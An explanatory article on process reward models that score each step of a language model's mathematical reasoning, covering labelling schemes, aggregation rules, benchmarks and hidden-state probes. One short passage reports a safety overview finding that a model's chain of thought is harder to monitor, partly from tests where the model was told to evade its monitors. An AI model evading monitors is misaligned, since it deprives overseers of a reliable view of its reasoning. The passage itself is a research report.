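# Process reward models as a standard for judging reasoning steps, and whether a model's internal geometry agrees with them

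## Reasoning steps, reward models and hidden states

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a language model's written reasoning. Most PRMs judge solutions to mathematics problems. Developers use them to choose among several attempts at a problem, to steer a search for a solution, and to decide during training which parts of an attempt deserve reward. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as central to the first and last of these uses. Researchers also use PRM scores, and the step labels PRMs are trained on, as a standard for judging intermediate reasoning. A separate and newer question is whether the internal state of the model that did the reasoning agrees with that standard.

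### Traces, steps and prefixes

A large language model (LLM) produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. On hard problems such models do better when they write out intermediate work before the answer. This written work is the chain of thought, and the whole text of one attempt is a trace. Take a small problem: a shop cuts the price of a $40 shirt by 25% and then adds 10% tax. What does the customer pay? Suppose a model writes this trace:

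- Step 1: 25% of $40 is $10, so the discount is $10.
- Step 2: $40 − $10 = $30.
- Step 3: 10% tax on $40 is $4, so the total is $30 + $4 = $34.

The first two steps are right. Step 3 calculates tax on the old price instead of the reduced one, and the answer should be $33.

A prefix is the problem plus the trace up to the end of some step, so this trace has three prefixes, and only the last contains a mistake. What counts as one step is partly a matter of convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the model was trained to put each step on its own line. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) cuts the text at blank lines. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists other options, including merging neighbouring steps,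 cutting according to the model's confidence, and scoring single tokens. The choice affects the labels. Step 3 above contains a wrong tax and a correct addition, so a finer cut would leave the error in step 3 and move the correct addition to a fourth step.

### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM) takes the problem and the complete trace and returns the estimated probability that the final answer is right. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines a PRM as a model that takes the problem, the steps so far and one new step, and returns a number for that step.

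Training labels for an ORM are easy to produce wherever a computer can check the answer. Developers sample many traces, label each by comparing its answer with the known one, and train the ORM on those labels. The shirt trace would be labeled "wrong", which doesn't show that two of its three steps are fine. The check can also accept faulty reasoning. If step 3 had read "10% of $40 is $3, so the total is $33", its two mistakes would have cancelled out and the trace would have been labeled correct.

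A PRM needs a judgment on every step, which takes much more work to collect. Lightman and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions and released the labels as the dataset PRM800K. Later teams often replaced the human labellers with a second LLM, or with rollouts, which are continuations sampled from a prefix to see how many end in the right answer. The number a PRM learns to predict depends on how the steps are labelled. It may be the chance that the step is sound, that everything up to it is sound, or that the final answer will be right.

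### From a prefix to a number

A PRM is usually a language model with a small change at its output. One common design asks for a verdict in a single token. Before an LLM picks its next token it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, keep only the logits of "+" (correct) and "-" (incorrect). With *a* for the first and *b* for the second, the score is

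score = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)).

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1.9 after step 3 of the shirt trace, the score is about 0.20.

The other common design replaces the part of the network that predicts the next token with a classifier head, a small network that outputs the score directly. Zhang and colleagues, who belong to Alibaba's Qwen model group, used two linear layers and read the score at the last token of each step. For the PRM the team later released, Qwen tells users to insert a special marker token after every step. The score is then the probability that the head classifies this marker as positive.

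The two designs are mathematically close. With only two options, the formula above reduces to the sigmoid of *a* − *b*, where the sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also gives the score of a classifier-type PRM as the sigmoid of one number, computed from the problem and the steps so far. It contrasts this type with generative PRMs, which take longer to run because they write a critique of the step before scoring it. A PRM that writes no critique can score all steps in a single pass over the trace, because the usual LLM design processes each token using only the text before it. The score for step 2 therefore cannot depend on what happens in step 3.

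### From step scores to a score for the trace

The standard use of a PRM is best-of-N selection. A model writes N traces for the same problem, the PRM scores their steps, and the system returns the answer from the highest-scoring trace. This requires a rule for combining the step scores into a single score for each trace.

Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to score the whole trace. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole trace is correct. Taking the minimum judges a trace by its lowest-scoring step. *VersaPRM* (2025) compares the minimum with the mean and the last step's score. Another option is the geometric mean, which corrects the product for the number of steps.

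These rules can disagree. Suppose a PRM gives the shirt trace 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, and suppose a second trace reaches $33 in eleven small steps that each score 0.85. (All of these scores are made up.)

| Rule | Flawed trace, 3 steps | Correct trace, 11 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.171 | 0.167 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Geometric mean | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Last step | 0.20 | 0.85 |

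The product ranks the flawed trace higher because each additional factor below 1 lowers the long trace's score. Lightman and colleagues noticed this slight bias against long solutions, but it did little harm to their results. When they chose among 1,860 traces per problem, selecting by the product gave the right final answer on 78.2% of problems, and selecting by the minimum did so on 77.6%.

The same bias means that omitting a step can raise a trace's score. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, gives an example with four steps scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Deleting the 0.7 step raises the product from 0.45 to 0.65, but the geometric mean only from 0.82 to 0.87. This calculation holds the other scores fixed, whereas a real PRM rescores the shortened trace and may give lower scores to steps that relied on the missing one. Zheng therefore also tested rescored traces in pools of 32 candidates.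 Adding a trace with a deleted step changed the winner more often under the product than under the geometric mean for all seven scoring models on both benchmarks, by about ten percentage points on average. For the Qwen PRM, the gap was only one or two points, few enough cases that it could be due to chance.

In the unedited pools, Zheng found that the product and the geometric mean of the same Qwen PRM step scores picked different traces on 121 of 500 grade-school problems and on 216 of 500 harder problems from the MATH dataset. Yet the number of right final answers was the same on the first set (447 each) and nearly the same on the second (372 and 369). Checking only final answers can therefore miss a large change in which reasoning the system selects.

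The best rule also depends on where the training labels came from. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on rollout labels did best when they used only the last step's score, while PRMs trained on labels from humans or an LLM did better with the product or the minimum. They argue that a rollout label is already a forecast of the final answer. Forecasts at successive steps overlap, so multiplying them makes little sense, and the last one covers the whole trace. Two earlier papers fit this pattern. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that the last step worked best for a PRM with rollout labels, and *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that it worked poorly for PRMs with human labels.

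Lightman and colleagues tested best-of-N selection with their PRM on recent science and mathematics exams, using 100 traces per question. The PRM picked a trace with the right final answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for their ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different data, so step labels don't explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues later found much smaller differences on seven mathematics benchmarks with eight traces per problem. A majority vote scored 66.2%, a 72-billion-parameter ORM 68.9%, and their PRM of the same size 69.3%. At least one of the eight answers was right in 74.7% of cases, the most any selector could achieve. All of these figures measure only whether the final answer is right, so they are weak evidence that a PRM judges individual steps well.

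### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

An LLM turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates that vector at each layer. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state there. *Qwen2.5 Math 7B SHARP Step*, a PRM built on a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. If the shirt trace were 60 tokens long, a model of this size would compute about six million hidden-state numbers for it. To get one vector per step, researchers commonly take the hidden state of the step's last token or average the hidden states of all its tokens. At any one layer, the three steps of the shirt trace are then three points in a 3,584-dimensional space. Geometric measures describe where these points lie relative to one another and how the path between them bends.

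A layer computes an update and adds it to the hidden state vector it receives. The running sum is called the residual stream. Later layers can use what earlier layers added, and the model computes its next-token logits from the final state.

To find out whether hidden states contain some piece of information, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a label from a hidden state. The simplest kind multiplies each of the state's 3,584 numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies the sigmoid. They train it on steps with known labels and test it on steps from other problems. A PRM with a classifier head also predicts a label from a hidden state, but that state belongs to the PRM, a second model processing the reasoning model's trace, and training has usually changed the PRM's whole network to make the label easy to read off. A probe uses the reasoning model's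 own states, unchanged. If it succeeds, the label is recoverable from those states, but this does not prove that the model uses the information.

Papers often report probe results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If three correct steps score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two wrong ones score 0.70 and 0.20, the correct step scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure needs no cut-off between "correct" and "wrong", and the share of wrong steps in the data does not affect it. A high AUROC can therefore make a detector look better than it is when errors are rare. If only one step in fifty is wrong, most of the steps that a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 flags as wrong may still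 be correct.

### Why compare the two

A PRM has only the text to go on. The hidden states of the reasoning model are what that model computes with. If they differed in some regular way between a sound step and a step like the third one in the shirt trace, they would offer a much cheaper check. Running a PRM means passing the whole trace through another large model, whereas the hidden states already exist once the reasoning model has written the trace, and a linear probe adds a few thousand multiplications per step. (The check does require access to the model's internals, which outside users of a closed model lack.)

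Hidden states might also reveal things that the text leaves out. The model computes them from the same words, so they contain no extra facts about the shirt, but they also depend on the model's weights and can hold intermediate results that the model never writes down. For example, a model might write $34 while its hidden state still encodes $30 as the right base for the tax, and no PRM could find that in the text. Only experiments can show whether anything like this happens often enough to be useful.

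The matter has become more pressing because the text may be becoming a less reliable record of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. The overview also stresses the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

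## Three things a step score can mean

A score for step 3 of the shirt trace can measure whether the step follows correctly from what precedes it, how likely the right final answer is from that point on, or whether the step raised or lowered that likelihood. Many papers use the word "correct" for all three, and on most steps the three agree. Where they disagree, studies can reach different results depending on which kind of label they treat as the truth.

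Local validity is whether a step is correct given the problem and the steps before it. Continuation value is the probability that a continuation sampled from a prefix ends in the right answer. For the prefix that ends with step *t*,

V_t = P(right final answer | problem and steps 1 to *t*),

and V_0 is the chance of success before the model has written anything. Progress is the change that a step brings about, V_t − V_{t−1}.

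Suppose a model solves the shirt problem 80% of the time. Illustrative values for the trace might then be:

| Prefix ends with | Locally valid? | Continuation value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | – | 0.80 | – |
| Step 1: the discount is $10 | Yes | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| Step 2: the reduced price is $30 | Yes | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| Step 3: tax on $40, total $34 | No | 0.20 | −0.70 |

The value after step 3 is above zero because one continuation in five goes back and corrects the tax. A step is unrecoverable if almost no continuation after it succeeds. Local validity depends only on the text, but the other two columns also depend on which model writes the continuations. A better model might catch the mistake nine times in ten, which would give step 3 a value of 0.90.

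### Local validity from human labels

PRM800K, released by Lightman and colleagues, is the best-known collection of human step labels. The labellers saw a problem, its correct final answer and a solution written by a model based on GPT-4. They did not see a reference solution, because it might have biased them toward one route. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Under the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, a positive step also moves toward the solution, and any other step is negative.

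The paper's main text describes neutral labels slightly differently, as marking ambiguous steps, which may be subtly misleading or may be technically valid but poor suggestions. Under either description, the labels mix local validity with a judgment of usefulness. The team usually counted neutral steps as positive, which brings the labels closer to measuring validity alone. Counting them as negative only lowered the best-of-N result from 78.2% to 77.4%.

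About 5% of the labels come from an early phase in which people compared several candidates for each next step. This often led to long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. For the rest, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues chose this stopping point to keep costs down and to make the comparison with outcome labels cleaner, because the step labels on a flawed solution then add only the location of the first mistake.

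In each of ten rounds, the team sampled many solutions, ranked them with its best PRM so far, and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers, which it called "convincing" wrong-answer solutions. Each contains at least one mistake that the PRM had missed, so labelling it is more informative than labelling an obvious blunder. The team retrained the PRM after each round. Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the right answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. The dataset is therefore a poor guide to how often models make mistakes. The labels also contain errors, since labellers needed only 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels on 30 questions to pass the entry test.

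The 78.2%, measured on 500 held-out MATH problems, was strong evidence for step labels in 2023, but it measures only whether the final answers were right. An earlier DeepMind study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), had people check the reasoning in traces that reached the right answer on grade-school problems. The share of these traces with at least one wrong step fell from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%.

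The 3.4% system used an outcome reward model, both in training and to choose among traces, although its result is often read as a success for step labels. Choosing with a PRM instead, without reinforcement learning, gave 3.5%. Both figures come from 200 problems per system, judged by raters who often disagreed. The 3.4% becomes 0% if both raters must see an error and 6.8% if one is enough, so the two systems are indistinguishable. Uesato and colleagues also found that their outcome reward models agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels they had been trained on, but warn that this may be specific to the dataset.

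Their labelling rule differs from the one for PRM800K. Annotators had a reference solution and marked the first "major mistake", a step that either states something incorrect or makes the correct solution unreachable unless the model undoes it. The second criterion depends on what can follow the step, so even these human labels partly reflect continuation value.

Validity labels no longer come only from humans. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes them from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that is given only the natural-language proof.

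### Continuation value from rollouts

Continuation value can be estimated without judging individual steps, by sampling K continuations from a prefix and taking the fraction that reach the known right answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Math-Shepherd* to label steps at scale, defining a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. For each problem, they sampled 15 solutions from each of two models and removed duplicates. A third model, the "completer", then wrote eight continuations from every step. This gave labels for about 440,000 solutions without any human step labels.

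The eight results can become a label in two ways. The soft estimate is the fraction of results that are right. The hard estimate is 1 if at least one result is right and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained on hard estimates, which were easier to fit into ordinary language-model training.

Hard labels are very lenient. If a step's true continuation value is V, the chance that at least one of K continuations succeeds is 1 − (1 − V)^K. Step 3, which contains the tax error, has V = 0.20, so with K = 8 it would receive the label "good" 83% of the time. With K = 4 the figure is 59%, so more sampling makes the problem worse.

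Wang and colleagues saw the same effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer agreed with the human labels 86% of the time with four continuations, but less often with more, which they suspected was due to false positives. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as the number of continuations grew, yet PRMs trained on either kind performed about equally well. Larger completers gave better labels, and one whose training data left out the test questions gave much worse labels. A rollout label therefore partly reflects what the completer has already learned.

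Soft labels have a different weakness, which is noise. With eight continuations and V = 0.20, the standard error of the estimate is 0.14. Progress is even harder to measure because it is the difference between two noisy estimates. The rise from 0.85 to 0.90 at step 2 has a standard error of about 0.16, three times the rise itself. Reducing that error to 0.025 would take roughly 350 continuations from each prefix.

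### Progress, and whose continuations measure it

Progress is hard to estimate, but it separates the quality of a step from the promise of the prefix it started from. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that continuation value mixes the two. They consider a search that can keep only a few partial solutions. One step from a promising prefix lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while another from a less promising prefix raises it by 0.20. If the search keeps the solutions with the highest continuation values, it can keep the harmful step and discard the helpful one. Progress measures only the change each step makes, so it ranks the helpful step higher. In reinforcement learning, this change is called the advantage of an action.

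They also reject local validity as the goal, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. Rewarding validity therefore may not improve the model most. This argument is about reaching correct final answers, and it gives no reason to call an incorrect step correct.

Setlur and colleagues' second claim is that progress should be measured using continuations from a separate model, the prover, rather than from the model being trained, which they call the base policy. A standard training algorithm already computes the base policy's advantages from the final outcomes, so adding them as a reward changes nothing. Progress is close to zero everywhere if the prover is so weak that it fails from almost every prefix, or so strong that it succeeds from almost every one. When they rewarded a strong prover's continuation value directly, the trained model learned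 only to rephrase the question, since the prover could always succeed from there.

The trade-off is easy to calculate for a best-of-K prover, which samples K continuations from the base policy and keeps a correct one if there is one. This turns a value V into 1 − (1 − V)^K. On a hard problem where a good step raises V from 0.05 to 0.10, a best-of-4 prover's value rises from 0.19 to 0.34, so the progress is about three times as large as under the base policy. If K is too high, the signal vanishes. At step 3 of the shirt trace, the value drops by 0.41 for a best-of-4 prover but by less than 0.001 for a best-of-32 prover.

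In tests with Gemma models of three sizes on MATH problems, best-of-4 was a better prover for the smallest model than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the weaker 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the large model itself. Setlur and colleagues used a reward that combined the base policy's continuation value with a weighted term for the prover's progress. Search with this combined score was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete traces with an ORM, and reinforcement learning needed about a sixth of the samples. All of these experiments used the final answer as the reference.

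### Where the three measures disagree

The first example is a true but useless step. After step 2, the model writes "The shirt cost $40 before the discount." The step is locally valid, and a PRM800K labeller would probably mark it neutral. The continuation value is high, but it was already 0.90 before this step, so progress is zero.

Usefulness is also hard to label directly. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses labels from a language model to train a PRM for systems that search documents while they reason. When a frontier model audited those labels, agreement on whether a reasoning step added new useful information was only 0.12 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 for answer steps. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the low figure is imprecise.

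Now suppose that after step 1 the model writes "$40 − $10 = $20", and a capable model continues from there. The capable model would have succeeded 98% of the time before the error and still succeeds 90% of the time after it, because it usually notices the mistake. The step is invalid and its progress is slightly negative, but its continuation value is as high as that of the correct step 2 in the original trace.

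Errors that cancel, like the pair described earlier, produce the sharpest conflict. If the two errors fall in separate steps, the steps after step 2 could be "The tax is 10% of $40", "10% of $40 is $3", and "$30 + $3 = $33".

| Step | Locally valid? | Continuation value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shirt cost $40 before the discount | Yes | 0.90 | 0 |
| $40 − $10 = $20 (a capable model continues) | No | 0.90 | −0.08 |
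| The tax is 10% of $40 | No | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| 10% of $40 is $3 | No | 0.95 | +0.75 |
| $30 + $3 = $33 | Yes | 1.00 | +0.05 |

The false multiplication receives by far the largest reward for progress. More rollouts would not fix this, because the label is already an accurate measure of the continuation value, 0.95, which is different from whether the step is valid.

### After the first mistake

Local validity becomes ambiguous after the first wrong step. Suppose the flawed trace continues with "So the customer pays $34." This follows from step 3 but is false. A labeller should mark it correct if the question is whether it follows from the previous steps, but wrong if the question is whether the reasoning so far is sound.

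Datasets avoid the choice by convention. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step before the first major mistake as correct, and that step and every later one as incorrect. PRM800K mostly has no labels after that point. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) say they predict only the position of the first wrong step because of the ambiguity.

The convention works worst when a model corrects itself. If the next step reads "Wait, the tax applies to $30, so it is $3 and the total is $33", it is correct on any ordinary reading, but the convention marks it as wrong. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to the convention in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* because current reasoning models often detect and revise their own mistakes. The convention also confines wrong labels to the end of a trace, so a detector that uses only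 a step's position in the trace may beat chance.

### How training objectives choose a target

Most PRMs learn by classification. Training raises the probability that the network assigns to each step's label, so the network learns to predict whatever the labels measure. The objective does not link one step's score to the next step's. Several newer methods use objectives that relate steps to each other or to the outcome.

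The simplest option is to keep both targets. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) trains one network with two output heads. One learns step correctness from labels by the language model DeepSeek-V3, and the other learns continuation value, for instance from eight rollouts per step. The final score is the correctness of the steps so far plus a weighted estimate of future success. The paper also compares the two kinds of model separately on PRMBench, a test of error detection. The correctness model was better at finding errors in early steps and the value model in late ones, which is direct evidence that the targets are not interchangeable. On a Chinese exam set, using the combined score to choose among 512 traces from a seven-billion-parameter model gave 50.4% right answers, against 47.3% for the PRM.

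Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, choose continuation value, but train on its order instead of its size. (A Q-value is the reinforcement-learning term for the expected result of an action. They use the log-odds of V, which has the same order.) Their method, PQM, rests on a short argument. The value after step 1 is an average over what may happen next:

V_1 = P(step 2 right) × V(if right) + P(step 2 wrong) × V(if wrong).

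If the value is 0.90 after a correct step 2 and 0.20 after a wrong one, and the step is correct 93% of the time, the average value before the step is 0.85. Once the correct step is written, that error is no longer possible, so the value rises to 0.90. Similarly, the value falls from one wrong step to the next because fewer chances remain to fix the mistake. Li and Li derive a full ranking from this, with later correct steps above earlier ones, all correct steps above V_0, and all wrong steps far below it.

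The ranking applies to an ideal policy that rarely goes wrong from a correct prefix and succeeds more often from correct prefixes than from wrong ones. The cancelling errors violate the last condition because the second error raises the value. PQM still worked well for selecting among solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, raising the share of correct final answers on 500 MATH problems from 39.8% to 51.4%.

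Conditional reward modeling (CRM), which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose, ties the step scores to the final answer. The model predicts h(t), the probability that step *t* enters a wrong state given that no earlier step did. A wrong state is one from which the trace can no longer yield the correct answer. The probability of having avoided one up to step *t* is

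S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

and the reward for a step is log(1 − h(t)). With h at 0.05, 0.05 and 0.80 for the shirt trace, S falls to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.18. Training pushes S at the last step toward 1 when the final answer is right. When the answer is wrong it pushes S toward 0 and also fits the position of the first wrong step, taken from Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. In a search with 100 samples per problem, CRM reached 63.0% on the 500 MATH problems, against 58.0% for an ordinary PRM trained on the same data.

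Under this definition, a trace with cancelling errors counts as having no wrong state, because its answer is right. S also can never rise, so a step that corrects the tax error leaves the score at 0.18 or lower.

Gan and colleagues drop that restriction. Their reasoning state is "good" if the derivation that the model currently maintains has no unresolved error, and "bad" otherwise. For every step the PRM predicts a break probability α (good turns bad) and a repair probability β (bad turns good). The probability *g* of being in the good state is then

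g_t = g_{t−1} × (1 − α_t) + (1 − g_{t−1}) × β_t.

If the probability after step 3 is again 0.18 and the correcting step has α = 0.05 and β = 0.90, the probability rises to 0.91. This target is still validity, but of the argument as it now stands, so the scores of steps after a mistake have a clear meaning.

Training combines human labels from a fifth of PRM800K with outcome labels filtered by a language model. The outcome labels reach earlier steps through the chain of transitions. Because PRM800K labels stop at the first mistake, they contain almost no examples of repair, so the model must learn about repair mainly from outcome labels, which brings back some of their ambiguity. Gan and colleagues report average gains of 5.6% in search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning over the Qwen PRM.

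Gadetsky and colleagues also target the first wrong step, but without labels. They insert "+" after each step before a candidate position and "−" at that position, then use a language model's probabilities for these marks to score the candidate. Suppose the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 after the three shirt steps, so "−" has a probability of 0.7 at step 3. The score for a first error at step 3 is the logarithm of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.57, and the score for no error is the logarithm of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.24. They score many traces together, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones, and train a PRM to favor high-scoring positions.

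The method uses neither human step labels nor known answers. It needed a correction because the joint score could become spuriously high when every trace in a batch had its error at the same position. On ProcessBench, a benchmark annotated with the first wrong step, the trained PRM was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same language model scoring each trace on its own. The PRM learns local validity as judged by one language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so any mistake that model consistently accepts will count as correct in training.

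## How often process reward models misjudge steps

Researchers usually test PRMs on two benchmarks, ProcessBench and PRMBench. PRMs miss many wrong steps on both. The number they miss depends mostly on the labels they were trained on and the difficulty of the problems.

### ProcessBench and PRMBench

*ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or judged every step correct. The model being tested must identify that step or classify the solution as error-free. A PRM's answer is the first step it scores below a cut-off.

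The benchmark's metric, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the model identifies the exact step with the error, and the share of correct solutions it accepts. A model that accepts every solution scores 0 because it finds no errors. One PRM trained by Zhang and colleagues located 53.1% of the errors in grade-school solutions and accepted 95.3% of the correct ones, for an F1 of 68.2.

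The same team published these averages over the benchmark's four problem sets in early 2025:

| Model | Type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | General LLM asked to find the error | 87.9 |
| Qwen PRM, 72 billion parameters | PRM | 78.3 |
| Qwen PRM, 7 billion parameters | PRM | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | General LLM asked to find the error | 61.9 |
| Qwen ORM, 72 billion parameters | ORM | 38.9 |
| Math-Shepherd | PRM | 31.5 |

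o1-mini, a general reasoning model, scored 87.9, higher than every dedicated PRM. Because it is now an old model, its score is better treated as a minimum for what current models can reach than as the record. The ORM did better than several PRMs, even though it had to score each prefix as if it were a separate solution. Averages also hide the effect of difficulty. The larger Qwen PRM located 78.7% of errors in solutions to grade-school problems but only 64.8% in Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

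PRMBench has 6,216 samples and 83,456 step labels. It plants errors in correct solutions and sorts the test cases into nine categories. Its main metric, PRMScore, averages the F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for recognising correct steps and the F1 for recognising wrong ones. A PRM that labels every step correct therefore cannot score above 50. At launch in January 2025, the best model scored 68.8 and humans scored 83.8.

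*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 65.5 for the smaller Qwen PRM and 68.0 after retraining, still just below the best launch score. The original Qwen PRM averaged 71.0 on the soundness categories but 52.1 on those for redundant and circular reasoning. Part of that gap arises because a redundant step can be locally valid, and the PRM never learned to judge redundancy.

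### Rollout labels and human labels

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same seven-billion-parameter model on different kinds of labels. They then tested each PRM on ProcessBench, where the reference is human step labels, and on best-of-8 selection, where the reference is only the final answer.

| Training labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
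| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions and differ only in the labels. The human-labelled PRM also differs in its data, and it has an advantage because ProcessBench uses human labels too. Even so, it did best on the olympiad problems despite having the fewest examples, all from the MATH dataset.

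The rollout PRM failed mainly on hard problems. On grade-school problems it had the highest F1 of the four, 74.0. On Omni-MATH it located 12.1% of the errors and accepted only 54.4% of the correct solutions, while the human-labelled PRM accepted 86.3%. Continuation value explains at least some of these failures. If a correct step on a hard problem leaves a 5% chance of success, there is a 66% chance that all eight continuations fail and the step gets the label "bad". Rollout labels are therefore too harsh on problems the model rarely solves. They are also too lenient when the model easily recovers from mistakes, because a wrong step can still lead to a correct answer.

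Best-of-8 selection ranks the PRMs trained on the Qwen rollouts, the LLM judge's labels and the human labels in the reverse order. Majority voting scores 66.2%, higher than all four PRMs in the table. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. On best-of-N, a PRM gains credit by overlooking the fault in such a solution and loses credit by rejecting it. They checked right-answer solutions from a Qwen model by hand and found that process errors were more common on harder problems.

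ProcessBench includes 521 solutions of this kind. A Qwen model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels found the wrong step in about 4% of them. The released Qwen PRMs found it in 56% and 66%, with the four problem sets weighted by size. Some PRMs also seem to have drifted toward judging outcomes. Four of the public PRMs that the team examined gave their lowest step score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

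The team addressed this with a consensus filter, which keeps a solution in the training set only if an LLM judge's step-by-step labels and the rollout labels mark the error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on those solutions did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on the full set with the rollout labels.

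Hard and soft rollout labels performed about equally well on unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering. Surprisingly, the most lenient threshold, which labels a step "good" if at least one of eight rollouts succeeds, beat all the stricter ones. It lets through many wrong steps, but a stricter threshold would mislabel even more correct steps on hard problems. A drawback of filtering is that it discards the cases in which validity and continuation value disagree, which are the most useful for teaching a PRM to tell the two apart.

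### Labels from answer probabilities

Rollouts also take a lot of compute. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) replaces them with a calculation on the model's own probabilities. A step's score is the change in the log-probability of the right answer minus the average change for up to four wrong answers, mostly sampled from the model. If a step of the shirt trace raises the probability of the right answer, $33, from 0.30 to 0.60 and lowers that of a single wrong answer, $34, from 0.20 to 0.10, its score is log 2 − log 0.5 ≈ 1.39. Labelling this way took 16% of the time and 2% of the generated tokens that eight rollouts per step needed.

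The study trained one PRM on these labels and another on rollout labels for the same 80,000 solutions, then compared the two models' score distributions on the MATH part of ProcessBench. It counted the step that humans labeled as the first error, and every step after it, as wrong.

| Measure | Rollout labels | Contrastive labels |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, ProcessBench MATH | 0.759 | 0.765 |
| Wasserstein distance, ProcessBench MATH | 0.092 | 0.135 |
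| Average ProcessBench F1 | 27.7 | 34.6 |
| PRMScore | 38.8 | 58.8 |

The Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, the scores of wrong steps would have to move to match the distribution of scores for correct steps. It is 47% larger with the contrastive labels (the paper's text gives about 80%, which doesn't match its table). The AUROC is almost the same, so the new PRM mostly spreads its scores further apart and ranks steps hardly any better. The method rescales its labels before training, which could by itself produce some of the extra distance.

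The F1 gains are more convincing, but Lee and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on each dataset, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. Both PRMs remain far behind the Qwen models, which were trained on much more data. A contrastive label still measures movement toward a known answer, so the false multiplication "10% of $40 is $3" would probably get a high score, as it does with rollouts.

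### Credit for plausible wrong steps

Agrawal and colleagues examined whether PRMs more often accept wrong steps (false positives) or reject correct ones (false negatives) on PRMBench.

| Model | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 78.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen PRM, 7 billion parameters | 69.3% | 4.6% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 49.1% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.1% |
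| GenPRM-7B | 26.1% | 47.8% |

They attribute the leniency to training data in which correct steps far outnumber wrong ones, and to an objective that fits each label separately. They describe leniency as a general bias of PRMs, but GenPRM, which writes a critique before it scores, errs toward strictness.

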